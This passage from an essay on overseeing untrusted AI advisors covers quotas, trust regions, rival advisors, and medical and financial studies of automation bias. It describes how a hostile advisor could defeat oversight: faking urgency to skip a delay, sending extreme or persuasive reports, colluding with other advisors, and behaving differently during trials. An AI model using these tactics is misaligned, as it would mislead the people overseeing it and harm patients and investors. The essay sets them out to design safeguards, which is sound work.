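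If the advisor is untrusted, the new information has to come from another source. If the overseer waits and then asks a hostile advisor what the valley is worth, the advisor can say it is worthless when it is valuable, and vice versa. The expected total then falls to $20 million, $40 million less than the overseer would have made by developing at once.

Delays and rollback both depend on something outside the advisor's control. A bank that holds large transfers for 24 hours can stop a fraudulent one only if somebody independent checks it during that time. A company can restore a database from yesterday's copy only if the advisor's commands can't reach the copy, and restoring it doesn't undo a leak of customer records. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient is bleeding. An advisor could use this to avoid a check by describing a case as urgent, so the overseer should decide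 beforehand, without the advisor's help, which emergencies justify skipping the delay.

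## Limiting how far unchecked advice can move a decision

An overseer who can't check an answer, wait for results or ask a mentor can still decide beforehand how far advice may change what they do. If an AI may approve at most 5% of the loans a bank would otherwise reject, a hostile AI can cause losses only on those loans. Economists have studied how to set such limits and what the overseer gives up by setting them.

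### Quotas

Fudenberg and Liang consider an overseer who knows what share of each group an action would help (the base rate), but not which people it would help. The action might be a medical treatment, which scores +1 for each patient it helps and −1 for each patient it doesn't. Not treating a patient scores 0. The overseer sets the share of each group to treat, and the advisor, who knows more about each patient, chooses whom to treat.

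Suppose treatment would benefit 40% of patients and harm the other 60%. Treating everyone would average −0.2, so an overseer without advice treats nobody and scores 0. With a quota of 40%, a helpful advisor picks exactly the patients who benefit, for an average of +0.4. A hostile advisor fills the quota with patients who would be harmed, for an average of −0.4. Without a quota, it would recommend treating all the patients who would be harmed, and the average would be −0.6.

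A quota of 20% halves both figures, to +0.2 and −0.2. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this pattern holds generally when nothing limits the advisor's information, with each extra point of possible gain adding a point of possible loss among the best available quotas. Quotas above the base rate lower the best case and worsen the worst case. At 60%, even a perfect advisor has to include 20% who don't benefit, so the best case falls to +0.2 and the worst case to −0.6. A quota therefore limits how much can be gained or lost but can't make the possible gain exceed the possible loss, so an overseer who gives the worst case more weight than the best should treat nobody.

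Anyone can audit a quota by counting patients. The best quota also always does at least as well as asking the advisor for each patient's chance of benefiting and treating everyone above 50%. That alternative lets a hostile advisor choose how many patients to treat as well as which ones.

### Restricting what the advisor sees

The overseer can reduce the harm a hostile advisor can do by withholding information. Suppose they choose the advisor's inputs so that no patient's chance of benefiting, given everything the advisor sees, is below 20%. The most useful inputs that meet this condition divide 100 patients into 25 who will certainly benefit and 75 who each have a 20% chance. The overseer sets the quota at 25%. A helpful advisor picks the 25 certain cases, for an average of +0.25 over the whole group. A hostile advisor does the most harm by picking 25 of the other 75. About 5 of them benefit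 and 20 don't, so the average is −0.15. With the same quota and unrestricted inputs, the average would have been −0.25.

For a base rate p below one half and a lowest visible chance of ℓ, the corresponding quota is (p − ℓ)/(1 − ℓ). The best case equals the quota, and the worst case is a loss of the quota times (1 − 2ℓ). With p = 40%:

| Lowest visible chance | Quota | Best case | Worst case | Possible gain per point of possible loss |
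| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40% | +0.40 | −0.40 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 25% | +0.25 | −0.15 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 14% | +0.14 | −0.06 | 2.5 |
| 35% | 8% | +0.08 | −0.02 | 3.3 |

The overseer should hide strong evidence that a treatment will fail, but not strong evidence that it will work. Suppose the overseer hid both, so that nobody's chance looked higher than 80%. A third of the patients would then have an 80% chance and the rest 20%. Treating a third would bring +0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst, both worse than the +0.25 and −0.15 from hiding only evidence of failure. Clear evidence of benefit lets a helpful advisor achieve more with fewer treatments, and a smaller quota gives a hostile advisor fewer treatments to misuse. Clear evidence that a treatment will fail mainly helps an advisor that wants to pick the wrong patients.

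When the base rate is above one half, the overseer treats everyone by default, and the advisor picks whom to leave out. The restriction is then reversed, so the advisor may see clear evidence that a treatment will fail but not clear evidence that it will work. A hostile advisor would use evidence that it will work to leave out the patients who need it most.

In the clinic example from the start, treating at most one patient in ten capped the clinic's gain at 1 point per patient and its loss at 0.5. If no patient's chance of being ill looks lower than 20%, the clinic can treat one in eight instead, which raises the maximum gain to 1.25 and lowers the maximum loss to 0.25.

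An overseer with several groups should start relying on the advisor in those where the base rate makes treatment a close decision. The lowest visible chance can't be higher than the base rate, because the patients' chances average to the base rate. In a group with a base rate of 40%, the overseer can ensure that nearly 40% of the treated patients benefit, even if a hostile advisor picks them. With a base rate of 10%, the overseer can ensure at most 10%, so each treatment loses at least 0.8 on average in the worst case.

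Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups. Suppose the overseer judges a plan by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. Their formulas then give the largest weight on the worst case at which it still pays to use the advisor:

| Age | Base rate | Distance from 50% | Largest weight on the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–39 | 44% | 6 points | 90% |
| 40–75 | 70% | 20 points | 71% |
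| Over 75 | 10% | 40 points | 56% |

With quotas alone, the limit would be 50% in every group. If successes and failures have different payoffs, the dividing line moves away from 50%. For the clinic, the line is at one third, so the clinic's base rate of 30% makes it a good candidate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also favours selective delegation. It proves that delegating every kind of problem requires nearly perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds can be rational under moderate misalignment if the AI's better knowledge brings large enough gains.

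These bounds hold whatever the advisor's aims, but they require the overseer to know how the inputs relate to outcomes. Fudenberg and Liang assume that suitable inputs exist. With five yes-or-no facts about each patient there are 32 combinations, and a hospital with good records could check that at least 20% of past patients benefited in each. With thirty such facts there are over a billion combinations, most of which would have no past patients, and free-text notes allow even more. The advisor must also have no other source of information, such as a name it can look up.

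### Clipping extreme reports

Quotas suit decisions about many people. For a single patient, the overseer can limit how much weight a report gets. In the model of Dworczak and Smolin, the advisor reports its true belief with known probability α and otherwise sends the most damaging message. They prove that the overseer's best rule always relies on a set of beliefs called the trust region. The overseer acts on any report inside the region as if it were true. The overseer treats a report outside it as if it were the closest one inside, where "closest" means that acting on it would lead to the smallest loss if the original report were true.

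In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to send a patient for further tests. Half the patients are sick. The doctor forms her own estimate from an interview, and the advisor forms one from an X-ray. Each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the two are independent once we know whether the patient is sick. If missing a sick patient is as bad as testing a healthy one, the lower edge of the trust region for α above one half is

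[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α)

and the upper edge is the same distance below 100%. For α = 75%, the region runs from 36% to 64%.

Suppose the doctor's own estimate of the chance that the patient is sick is 30%, and the advisor reports 98%. If she took the report at face value, the combined chance would be 95%, and she would order the test. With the trust region, she treats the 98% as 64%, so the combined chance is 43% and she doesn't order it. As in the choice of age groups, the advisor can change her decision only when it was already close, which here means her own estimate is between 36% and 64%.

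A hostile advisor does more damage with extreme reports than with moderate ones, so a moderate report comes from a truthful advisor and the doctor can safely take it at face value. If the patient is probably sick, for example, the most damaging lie is a very low number. If missing a sick patient is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the trust region (the range of reports the doctor takes at face value) moves up. The doctor then accepts high reports more readily and is more sceptical of low ones, which suggest that the patient is healthy.

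In this example we can also work out how often the doctor decides correctly under different rules:

| Rule | Truthful advisor | Hostile advisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the advisor | 75% | 75% |
| Trust 36–64% (best if α is 75%) | 80% | 66% |
| Trust 24–76% (best if α is 90%) | 82% | 55% |
| Take every report at face value | 83% | 25% |

If the doctor trusts only reports from 36% to 64%, rather than trusting every report, her accuracy is 3 points lower when the advisor is truthful and 41 points higher when it is hostile.

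The probability α is an agent assumption that a good test record can't establish. But the doctor needs α only to choose the trust region. If she chooses 36–64%, no advisor can lower her accuracy below 66%, so the harm is at most 9 points whatever α really is. If she wrongly believes α is 90% and chooses the wider region, the limit rises to 20 points.

These limits assume that the doctor's own estimate is as good as it would be without the advisor. It may not be, since Dworczak and Smolin cite evidence that wrong AI suggestions make even experienced radiologists less accurate. The doctor can reduce this risk by writing down her estimate before she sees the report.

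### How truthful an advisor has to be

How high α must be for advice to be useful depends on the task. In a game where one of N equally likely boxes contains a prize, the overseer opens one box and the advisor knows where the prize is. Without advice, the overseer wins with probability 1/N. An overseer who always follows the advice wins whenever the advisor is truthful, so they win with probability at least α. Following the advice is therefore better whenever α is above 1/N, which is 50% with two boxes and 10% with ten.

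Below the threshold, a hostile advisor can make the reports worthless. Suppose there are ten boxes, α is 5%, and the advisor, when hostile, names the right box 5.3% of the time and each wrong box 10.5% of the time. Once the truthful reports are included, each box is named exactly 10% of the time wherever the prize is, so the report carries no information. The hostile advisor has to tell the truth occasionally because otherwise the overseer could learn to avoid the box it names.

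Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2 if any change in belief is useful to the overseer. Its exact value depends on what the advisor knows.

The threshold can be as low as 10% only because the overseer has little to lose. Someone who opens a box at random is wrong nine times out of ten anyway, so a lie can hardly make things worse. If a wrong box instead carries a penalty equal to the value of the prize, and the overseer may decline to play, then following the advisor earns α − (1 − α) on average. This is positive only if α is above one half, however many boxes there are. This game would be more realistic for a doctor choosing among ten drugs, nine of which are dangerous for the patient.

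The threshold is also at least one half whenever the overseer has just two actions and no information about the individual case. The best rule is then almost always to trust every report or none. Let G be the average gain from taking the second action when it is better, and L the average loss from taking it when it is worse, both averaged over all cases. The overseer should trust the advisor if α exceeds max(G, L) / (G + L). For the clinic, G is 3 and L is 3.5, which gives the earlier threshold of 54%.

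### Rival advisors

An overseer with several untrusted advisors may be able to use their disagreements. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and both lawyers know which ones. The judge earns 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor earns points only for convictions, 2 if the defendant is guilty and 1 if innocent. The defence lawyer earns points only for acquittals, 2 if the defendant is innocent and 1 if guilty. Neither lawyer has the same goal as the judge, but the two lawyers' points always add up to the judge's.

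Each lawyer first commits to a way of reporting the evidence. If both act as though the judge listens to nobody else, the result is poor. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows nothing convicts everyone. The defence lawyer says "innocent" about all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones, which leaves the judge with even odds, and she acquits when the odds are even. For 300 defendants:

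| Outcome | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence, everyone convicted | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Each lawyer ignores the other | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| All the evidence comes out | 600 | 400 | 200 |

The judge has so far gained nothing from hearing two lawyers with opposite aims, but neither of the first two outcomes can last once the lawyers take each other into account. In the first, the defence lawyer would do better by revealing everything, and in the second the prosecutor would. Any other outcome that gives the judge fewer than 600 points cannot last either. The lawyers then share fewer than 600 points between them, so at least one gets less than they would from full disclosure, and either lawyer can bring about full disclosure alone.

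The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisors' payoffs, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's payoff for every action and every state of the world. Geometrically, the user's payoff function lies near the convex hull of the advisors' payoff functions, the set of all their weighted averages. The user doesn't need to know the weights. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Collina and colleagues prove three theorems about Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no advisor can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

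1. The user consults every advisor and makes the best use of what she learns. If a single aligned advisor could teach her the best action, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that advisor.
2. The user consults every advisor, honestly reports her current estimates in each round, and picks better-looking actions more often without always picking the best. She still comes close to the best possible result if her information and the advisors' overlap enough. Her shortfall is at most 2ε plus terms for estimation errors and imperfect choices.
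3. The user tries out every advisor and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. In every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than with an aligned advisor, with no further conditions on what anyone knows.

These results limit how much worse the outcome can be than with an aligned advisor, which is a stronger guarantee than the quotas and trust regions offer. But the second theorem is far from practical. For a choice between two actions, its formula requires about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee estimates within 0.1 of the truth with 99% probability.

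Collina and colleagues tested how easily the condition holds. They had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios as the user, then created the advisors by giving it 100 rewordings of the same instructions. The best weighted average of the advisors had about 52% less error than the best single advisor. When the target was people's average ratings of films, the reduction was about 71%, but an unweighted average did worse than the best single advisor. In American opinion surveys, weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

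In simulations of the third theorem's game with up to six advisors, the user's payoff in her worst equilibrium never fell below the theoretical bound, and adding a second advisor usually raised that payoff considerably. These results support the theorem's logic. The scoring tests are weaker evidence about hostile advisors, because most of the advisors simulated in them were imperfect attempts to match the user's taste.

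### Can users pick the best advisor?

The third theorem assumes that the user can tell which advisor serves her best. If users judge by how an answer sounds, competition for them can reward the wrong advisor. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. The share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. When real people compared pairs of product descriptions, they preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons, although that model misrepresented products slightly more often (2.6% of the time, up from 2.3%).

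When users differ, a company that offers them all the same model may withhold information from everyone to prevent some of them from making decisions it dislikes. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that every user can then get useless advice, even under a condition that would protect them all if each company personalised its model.

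### Collusion and shared biases

In a Nash equilibrium, no advisor can gain by changing strategy alone, but advisors may still gain by colluding. In the courtroom, the lawyers can never share more than 600 points, so no secret agreement could leave both better off than full disclosure would. But the guarantee can fail if the advisors can pay each other and one has much more at stake.

Suppose 50 patients need drug A, 50 need drug B, and a doctor without advice prescribes A to all 100. The two manufacturers advise the doctor, and each earns a point for every patient who gets the right drug. The maker of A also gains 5 points for each patient on A and loses 5 for each on B. The maker of B gains 1 point for each patient on B and loses 1 for each on A. The doctor earns one point per correct prescription, which equals a weighted average of the manufacturers' scores, with a weight of one sixth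 on the maker of A and five sixths on the maker of B. If neither manufacturer gives useful advice, the maker of A scores 550 and the maker of B scores −50. With honest advice, both score 100. The maker of B would therefore speak up, unless the maker of A gave it 200 points to stay silent. Both would then score higher than with honest advice, but half the patients would get the wrong drug.

Advisors with a common interest can withhold information without agreeing to do so. Suppose the judge can also adjourn a trial, which is worth 1.7 points to her, more than the 1.67 she averages by convicting everyone. If each lawyer earns 3 points from an adjournment, neither will reveal anything that would help her reach a verdict. Her payoff is no longer a weighted average of theirs, so the theorems don't apply. AI advisors from competing companies could similarly share an interest in weaker oversight.

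Shared mistakes in training have a similar effect. Collina and colleagues show that the condition probably holds if there are enough advisors whose errors are independent and average out to zero. With ten actions and ten states of the world, their formula requires 415 advisors for a 95% chance of getting within 0.1 of the user's payoff. There are far fewer leading AI developers than that, and their models' errors are unlikely to be independent because the developers use similar data and methods. If every advisor overvalues the same outcome by 0.1, any weighted average of their valuations will also be 0.1 too high, however many advisors there are.

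Ordinary market forces may also weaken when everyone shares a risk. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing power to unauthorised tasks. Diversion makes the remaining useful computing power more valuable, and the resulting prices discourage further diversion. But Pinter assumes that diversion also raises the risk of a loss common to all humans. That loss reduces the return to production more than it reduces the agents' reward from diverting. This weakens the effect of prices, and the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. With plausible parameter values, the model predicts a low level for now, but those values came from frontier AI models, so the prediction itself relies on unchecked advice.

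Whether diversity among advisors is an assumption about the environment or about the agents depends on where it comes from. A court assigns one lawyer to each side, and anyone can check who pays them. In the doctor's example, each drug has one maker, which is also easy to verify. The opposing interests in these cases are close to an environmental assumption. For AI systems that acquire their aims in training, the claim that those aims average out to the user's is an agent assumption about the whole group.

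This condition is still a much weaker assumption than trusting any one advisor. Adding a completely hostile advisor to a group that meets it doesn't break the guarantee, because the weighted average can give that advisor a weight of zero. But an overseer can't create the required diversity just by assigning roles. Telling one copy of a model to prosecute and another to defend doesn't ensure that they adopt those aims, and both copies probably share any hidden aim the model has.

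## Medical advice and how well human reviewers catch errors

Medicine mostly relies on a doctor, rather than a rival advisor, to stop a bad recommendation. It also has several features that help an overseer, as urinary tract infections show. *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) describes how clinics deal with these infections. Nearly half of women have at least one, so doctors see many similar cases and know roughly how often bacteria cause the symptoms. A laboratory can determine from a urine sample whether bacteria are present in two to four days, so an advisor that was often wrong about these infections would soon have a bad record.

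But the doctor has to decide about antibiotics during the visit, before the laboratory result arrives, and an untreated infection can occasionally lead to sepsis and death. The result lets the clinic correct how it uses the advisor, but it cannot help a patient who has already suffered irreversible harm. The patient's main protection is the doctor's own judgement, and the doctor may have only a few minutes to decide.

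### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested that judgement with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference works. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

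Three assessors, who didn't know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with advice containing the planted errors. Physicians with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of bad advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those physicians did as well on the cases with sound advice as the first group did, they put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors, even though they had the time, training and reference works to reject the advice.

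Some of those failures might have happened anyway. The trial compared good advice with bad advice and had no group working without AI, so an unknown part of the difference may be benefit from the good advice rather than harm from the bad advice.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a more reassuring study, in which bad AI advice left physicians' accuracy about the same but lowered laypeople's by about 21%. Physicians still deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, which is another reason for them to write down a diagnosis first.

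### Persuasive explanations

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI advisor's explanations help the person reviewing its advice. The participants were 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 points among five possible drugs, according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without an explanation, and could change their answer. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates. GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases, and the students had averaged 62% on similar questions beforehand.

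The table shows the average share of points that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| GPT-4o's recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

The explanations made both right and wrong recommendations more convincing. They did the most harm to students who had started with the right answer. When GPT-4o contradicted these students, they ended up giving the right drug 35.7% of their points if it gave no explanation and 21.3% if it gave one.

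Explanations raised average accuracy across all cases by 3.3 points, but only because GPT-4o was usually right. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would lower average accuracy for any advisor that was right less than 44% of the time. GPT-4o was also trying to answer correctly, while a hostile advisor could write its most persuasive explanations for its worst recommendations.

Showing the AI's uncertainty did not prevent the harm from wrong advice. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when GPT-4o gave probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, and by 3.1 points when it named a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities amplify the harm, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

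Other results depend on the reader and the type of explanation. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly worse, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. Radiologists did better in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, which *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises. Their diagnoses were most accurate when the model showed step-by-step reasoning, which also helped them judge when to rely on it. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A hospital that uses an untrusted advisor should therefore choose the explanation format itself, since the advisor could otherwise pick the most misleading one.

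### Patients who contradict the advice

Doctors also see what happens to their patients, which gives them a second chance to notice bad advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors use that chance. Physicians recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as hardly sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

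The drug helped everyone in the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, and nobody in the second, which had 118. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Physicians treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
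| Physicians treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating, "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug had substantial effects. If the physicians in the first experiment had treated the "low sensitivity" patients as often as the others, each would have seen about five more patients recover.

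The false labels in the first experiment affected treatment in a way that made them look correct. At the physicians' average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, so anyone who counted recoveries by label would have concluded that the AI was right. The difference arose only because physicians withheld the drug from more of the "low sensitivity" patients. Comparing only the treated patients would have revealed the error, since about 70% of them recovered under either label.

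In the second experiment, the labels did not differ in this way. But most "high sensitivity" patients who recovered had taken the drug, because most of the group had taken it. To see that the drug was useless, a physician had to pay attention to the few who recovered without it.

The task was much simpler than real practice, where doctors know their patients' histories and have more than two options. Vinas and colleagues also told the participants nothing about how the AI worked or whether anyone had validated it, so many may have assumed it had been tested. The experiments show that prompt, accurate feedback is not enough if a person has to notice the pattern unaided. A hospital's software could make the right comparison automatically.

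### The opposite error

Doctors can also trust an AI too little. Huang and colleagues surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians, who each assessed six written cases of a suspected urinary infection. The physicians estimated the probability of a bacterial infection before and after seeing a test result. Some saw a result from a urine dipstick, which all the physicians knew well, and the others saw one from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history. The researchers set both tests to detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of patients without one.

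A physician who starts at 50% should therefore move to 67% after a positive result from either test and to 25% after a negative one. Physicians actually changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points for the dipstick and 10.9 for the AI, which is 41% less. About a third of those with the AI tool hardly changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick.

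The physicians also misread the AI in ways that general caution does not explain. A negative result from a test like this is more informative than a positive one. The physicians allowed for that with the dipstick but not with the AI, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. In a later part of the survey, some physicians saw both results and still treated the dipstick as new evidence, even though they had learned that the AI had already taken it into account.

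Huang and colleagues had told the physicians how accurate the tool was and asked them to assume that it was clinically approved, so those who discounted its result did so despite having reason to trust it. Whether a physician used the tool was related to how much technology their clinic already used, and not to the quality of their prescribing. If such a tool were hostile, some clinics would be protected and others exposed for reasons unrelated to the tool's quality.

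Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that physicians don't know how to use advice that conflicts with their own judgement, which could lead them either to follow wrong advice or to reject correct advice. Which error they make may depend on how the advice is presented, since the Danish physicians got only a positive or negative result from an unfamiliar tool, while the students in China got paragraphs of medical reasoning.

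### A check that people could do

In a diagnosis, a reviewer who accepts bad advice may simply have had no way to know better. An experiment on investing removes that excuse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Each participant had first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. The funds then differed only in their fees:

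- Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value.
- Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3% of the final value.

For someone investing 100 units, A leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 after fees and B leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so B is better whatever the index does. For someone investing 45 units, A is better. An investor can always find the better fund here with a simple rule, which is to add the purchase fee, as a percentage of the amount invested, to the percentage taken at the end and pick the fund with the lower total. At 100 units, the totals are 11% for A and 9% for B.

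Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. Others first talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or to another participant. The researchers randomly assigned each advisor a fund to promote, and human advisors earned a bonus if the investor chose it. In one version of the chatbot experiment, participants learned that the bot came from their bank and that their choice affected a bonus for the bank.

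| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human advisor | 80.1% | 48.8% |

This experiment does measure harm, because one group had no advice. The neutral chatbot reduced correct choices by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse fund, and telling people about the bank's interest made no significant difference. The model could identify the better fund, picking it 99% of the time when the researchers asked neutrally. By these figures, talking to the neutral chatbot improves a person's chances only if it is more than 55% likely to promote the better fund.

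The participants had little reason to do the arithmetic, though, because with the returns in the experiment, choosing the worse fund cost less than ten pence on average. People might check more carefully when choosing a pension. But a small difference in annual fees can look just as unimportant on the day of the decision, even though it can add up to a large sum over thirty years.

In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg concluded that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that providers should have to monitor and audit the advice. An even simpler protection for this task would be a calculator next to the chat window, which could show what each fund leaves after fees without relying on anything the chatbot wrote. An answer that anyone can check gives a worst-case guarantee only if a person or program checks it.

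### Counting outcomes across many patients

A radiologist can't calculate whether a faint shadow is cancer, but a health service can test whether an AI improves results overall by using it for a random half of patients and comparing their outcomes with those of the other half. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the largest example in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

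The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The main outcome was how many women developed an interval cancer, meaning one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years after the last one.

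Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, while the standard procedure detected 73.8%. It caused no more false alarms and reduced the radiologists' reading workload. The control group received the care that women would have had without the AI, so the trial measured harm directly, and by these measures the AI was beneficial.

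The count includes the effect of radiologists deferring to the AI too much or too little, so the result doesn't depend on a radiologist judging correctly whether to trust it in a particular case. This avoids the problem in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, where each physician had to draw conclusions from 60 patients whose treatment depended on the advice. People were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI, so the advisor couldn't create a difference between the groups by influencing who was in them.

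But even 106,000 women are too few to reliably detect a small difference in a rare outcome. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. A trial would need about 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. A hostile AI that caused radiologists to miss one extra cancer per 10,000 women would cause 100 missed cancers in a million women. Among the women screened with AI in this trial, it would have added about five cases to the 82, and nobody would have noticed.

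An average can also hide harm to particular people. If the AI failed only for women with a rare combination of features, its overall results could still look excellent. The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. Applying its results to a later version of the software, or to a system that can tell when it is in a trial, requires an agent assumption.

The Swedish procedure has a further protection that does not depend on the count. A radiologist looks at every image, so a woman whose image gets a low score from the AI misses only the second reading. Like a cap on the number of treatments, this limits what the AI's score can do. The AI's markings could still cause a subtler harm by drawing the radiologist's attention away from a tumour.

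### The review test in US law

American regulation uses some of these task properties to decide which medical software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. A law from 2016 excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document that the agency revised in January 2026, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

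1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

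An AI that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it still counts as a device. So does software that makes recommendations directly to patients, because the third condition requires a health professional. The fourth condition comes closest to testing whether someone can check the answer. The FDA recommends that software meet this condition by plainly describing how it works, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, and by pointing out any missing or unexpected information about the patient.

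Time matters for the fourth condition. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and says that urgency makes this worse. Its examples separate otherwise similar tasks:

- Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can escape FDA oversight, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours cannot.
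- Software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain can escape it, but software that does the same for acute pain after an injury cannot.

Many cases fall between these. The FDA's examples of software it does not plan to regulate as a device include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A doctor treating a urinary infection has to decide within one visit, which may or may not count as time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined what counts. The revision moved the rule about urgency from the third condition to the fourth, but the law firm sees no change in the FDA's overall approach.

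The test suits an untrusted advisor because it doesn't require anyone to know the software's aims. But it measures whether a professional *can* review a recommendation, and the experiments in Pakistan and China show that a professional who can may still miss the error.

Software that meets all four conditions does not go through the FDA's device review, so catching its errors depends more on the professional's judgement. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that their software meets the fourth condition. A useful way to run such a test would be to plant errors in the recommendations, as Qazi and colleagues did, and count how many of them users catch.

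### Services that buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied a similar problem with human advisors who sell credence goods, which are services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Car repairs are a standard example, since the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the new parts. Similarly, a patient who takes an antibiotic and recovers doesn't know whether they needed it, because they might have recovered anyway. In the second experiment by Vinas and colleagues, even physicians who saw 60 outcomes failed to recognise that a drug was useless.

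The seller of a credence good can cheat in three ways: by providing too little, by providing too much, or by charging for something they did not provide. The economists Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer showed in 2006 that a market can avoid wrong treatments under either of two conditions, provided that customers have similar needs and stay with the seller who made the diagnosis:

- Liability: the seller has to solve the customer's problem and cannot get away with a treatment that is too weak.
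- Verifiability: the customer can see which treatment they received, so the seller cannot charge for a different one.

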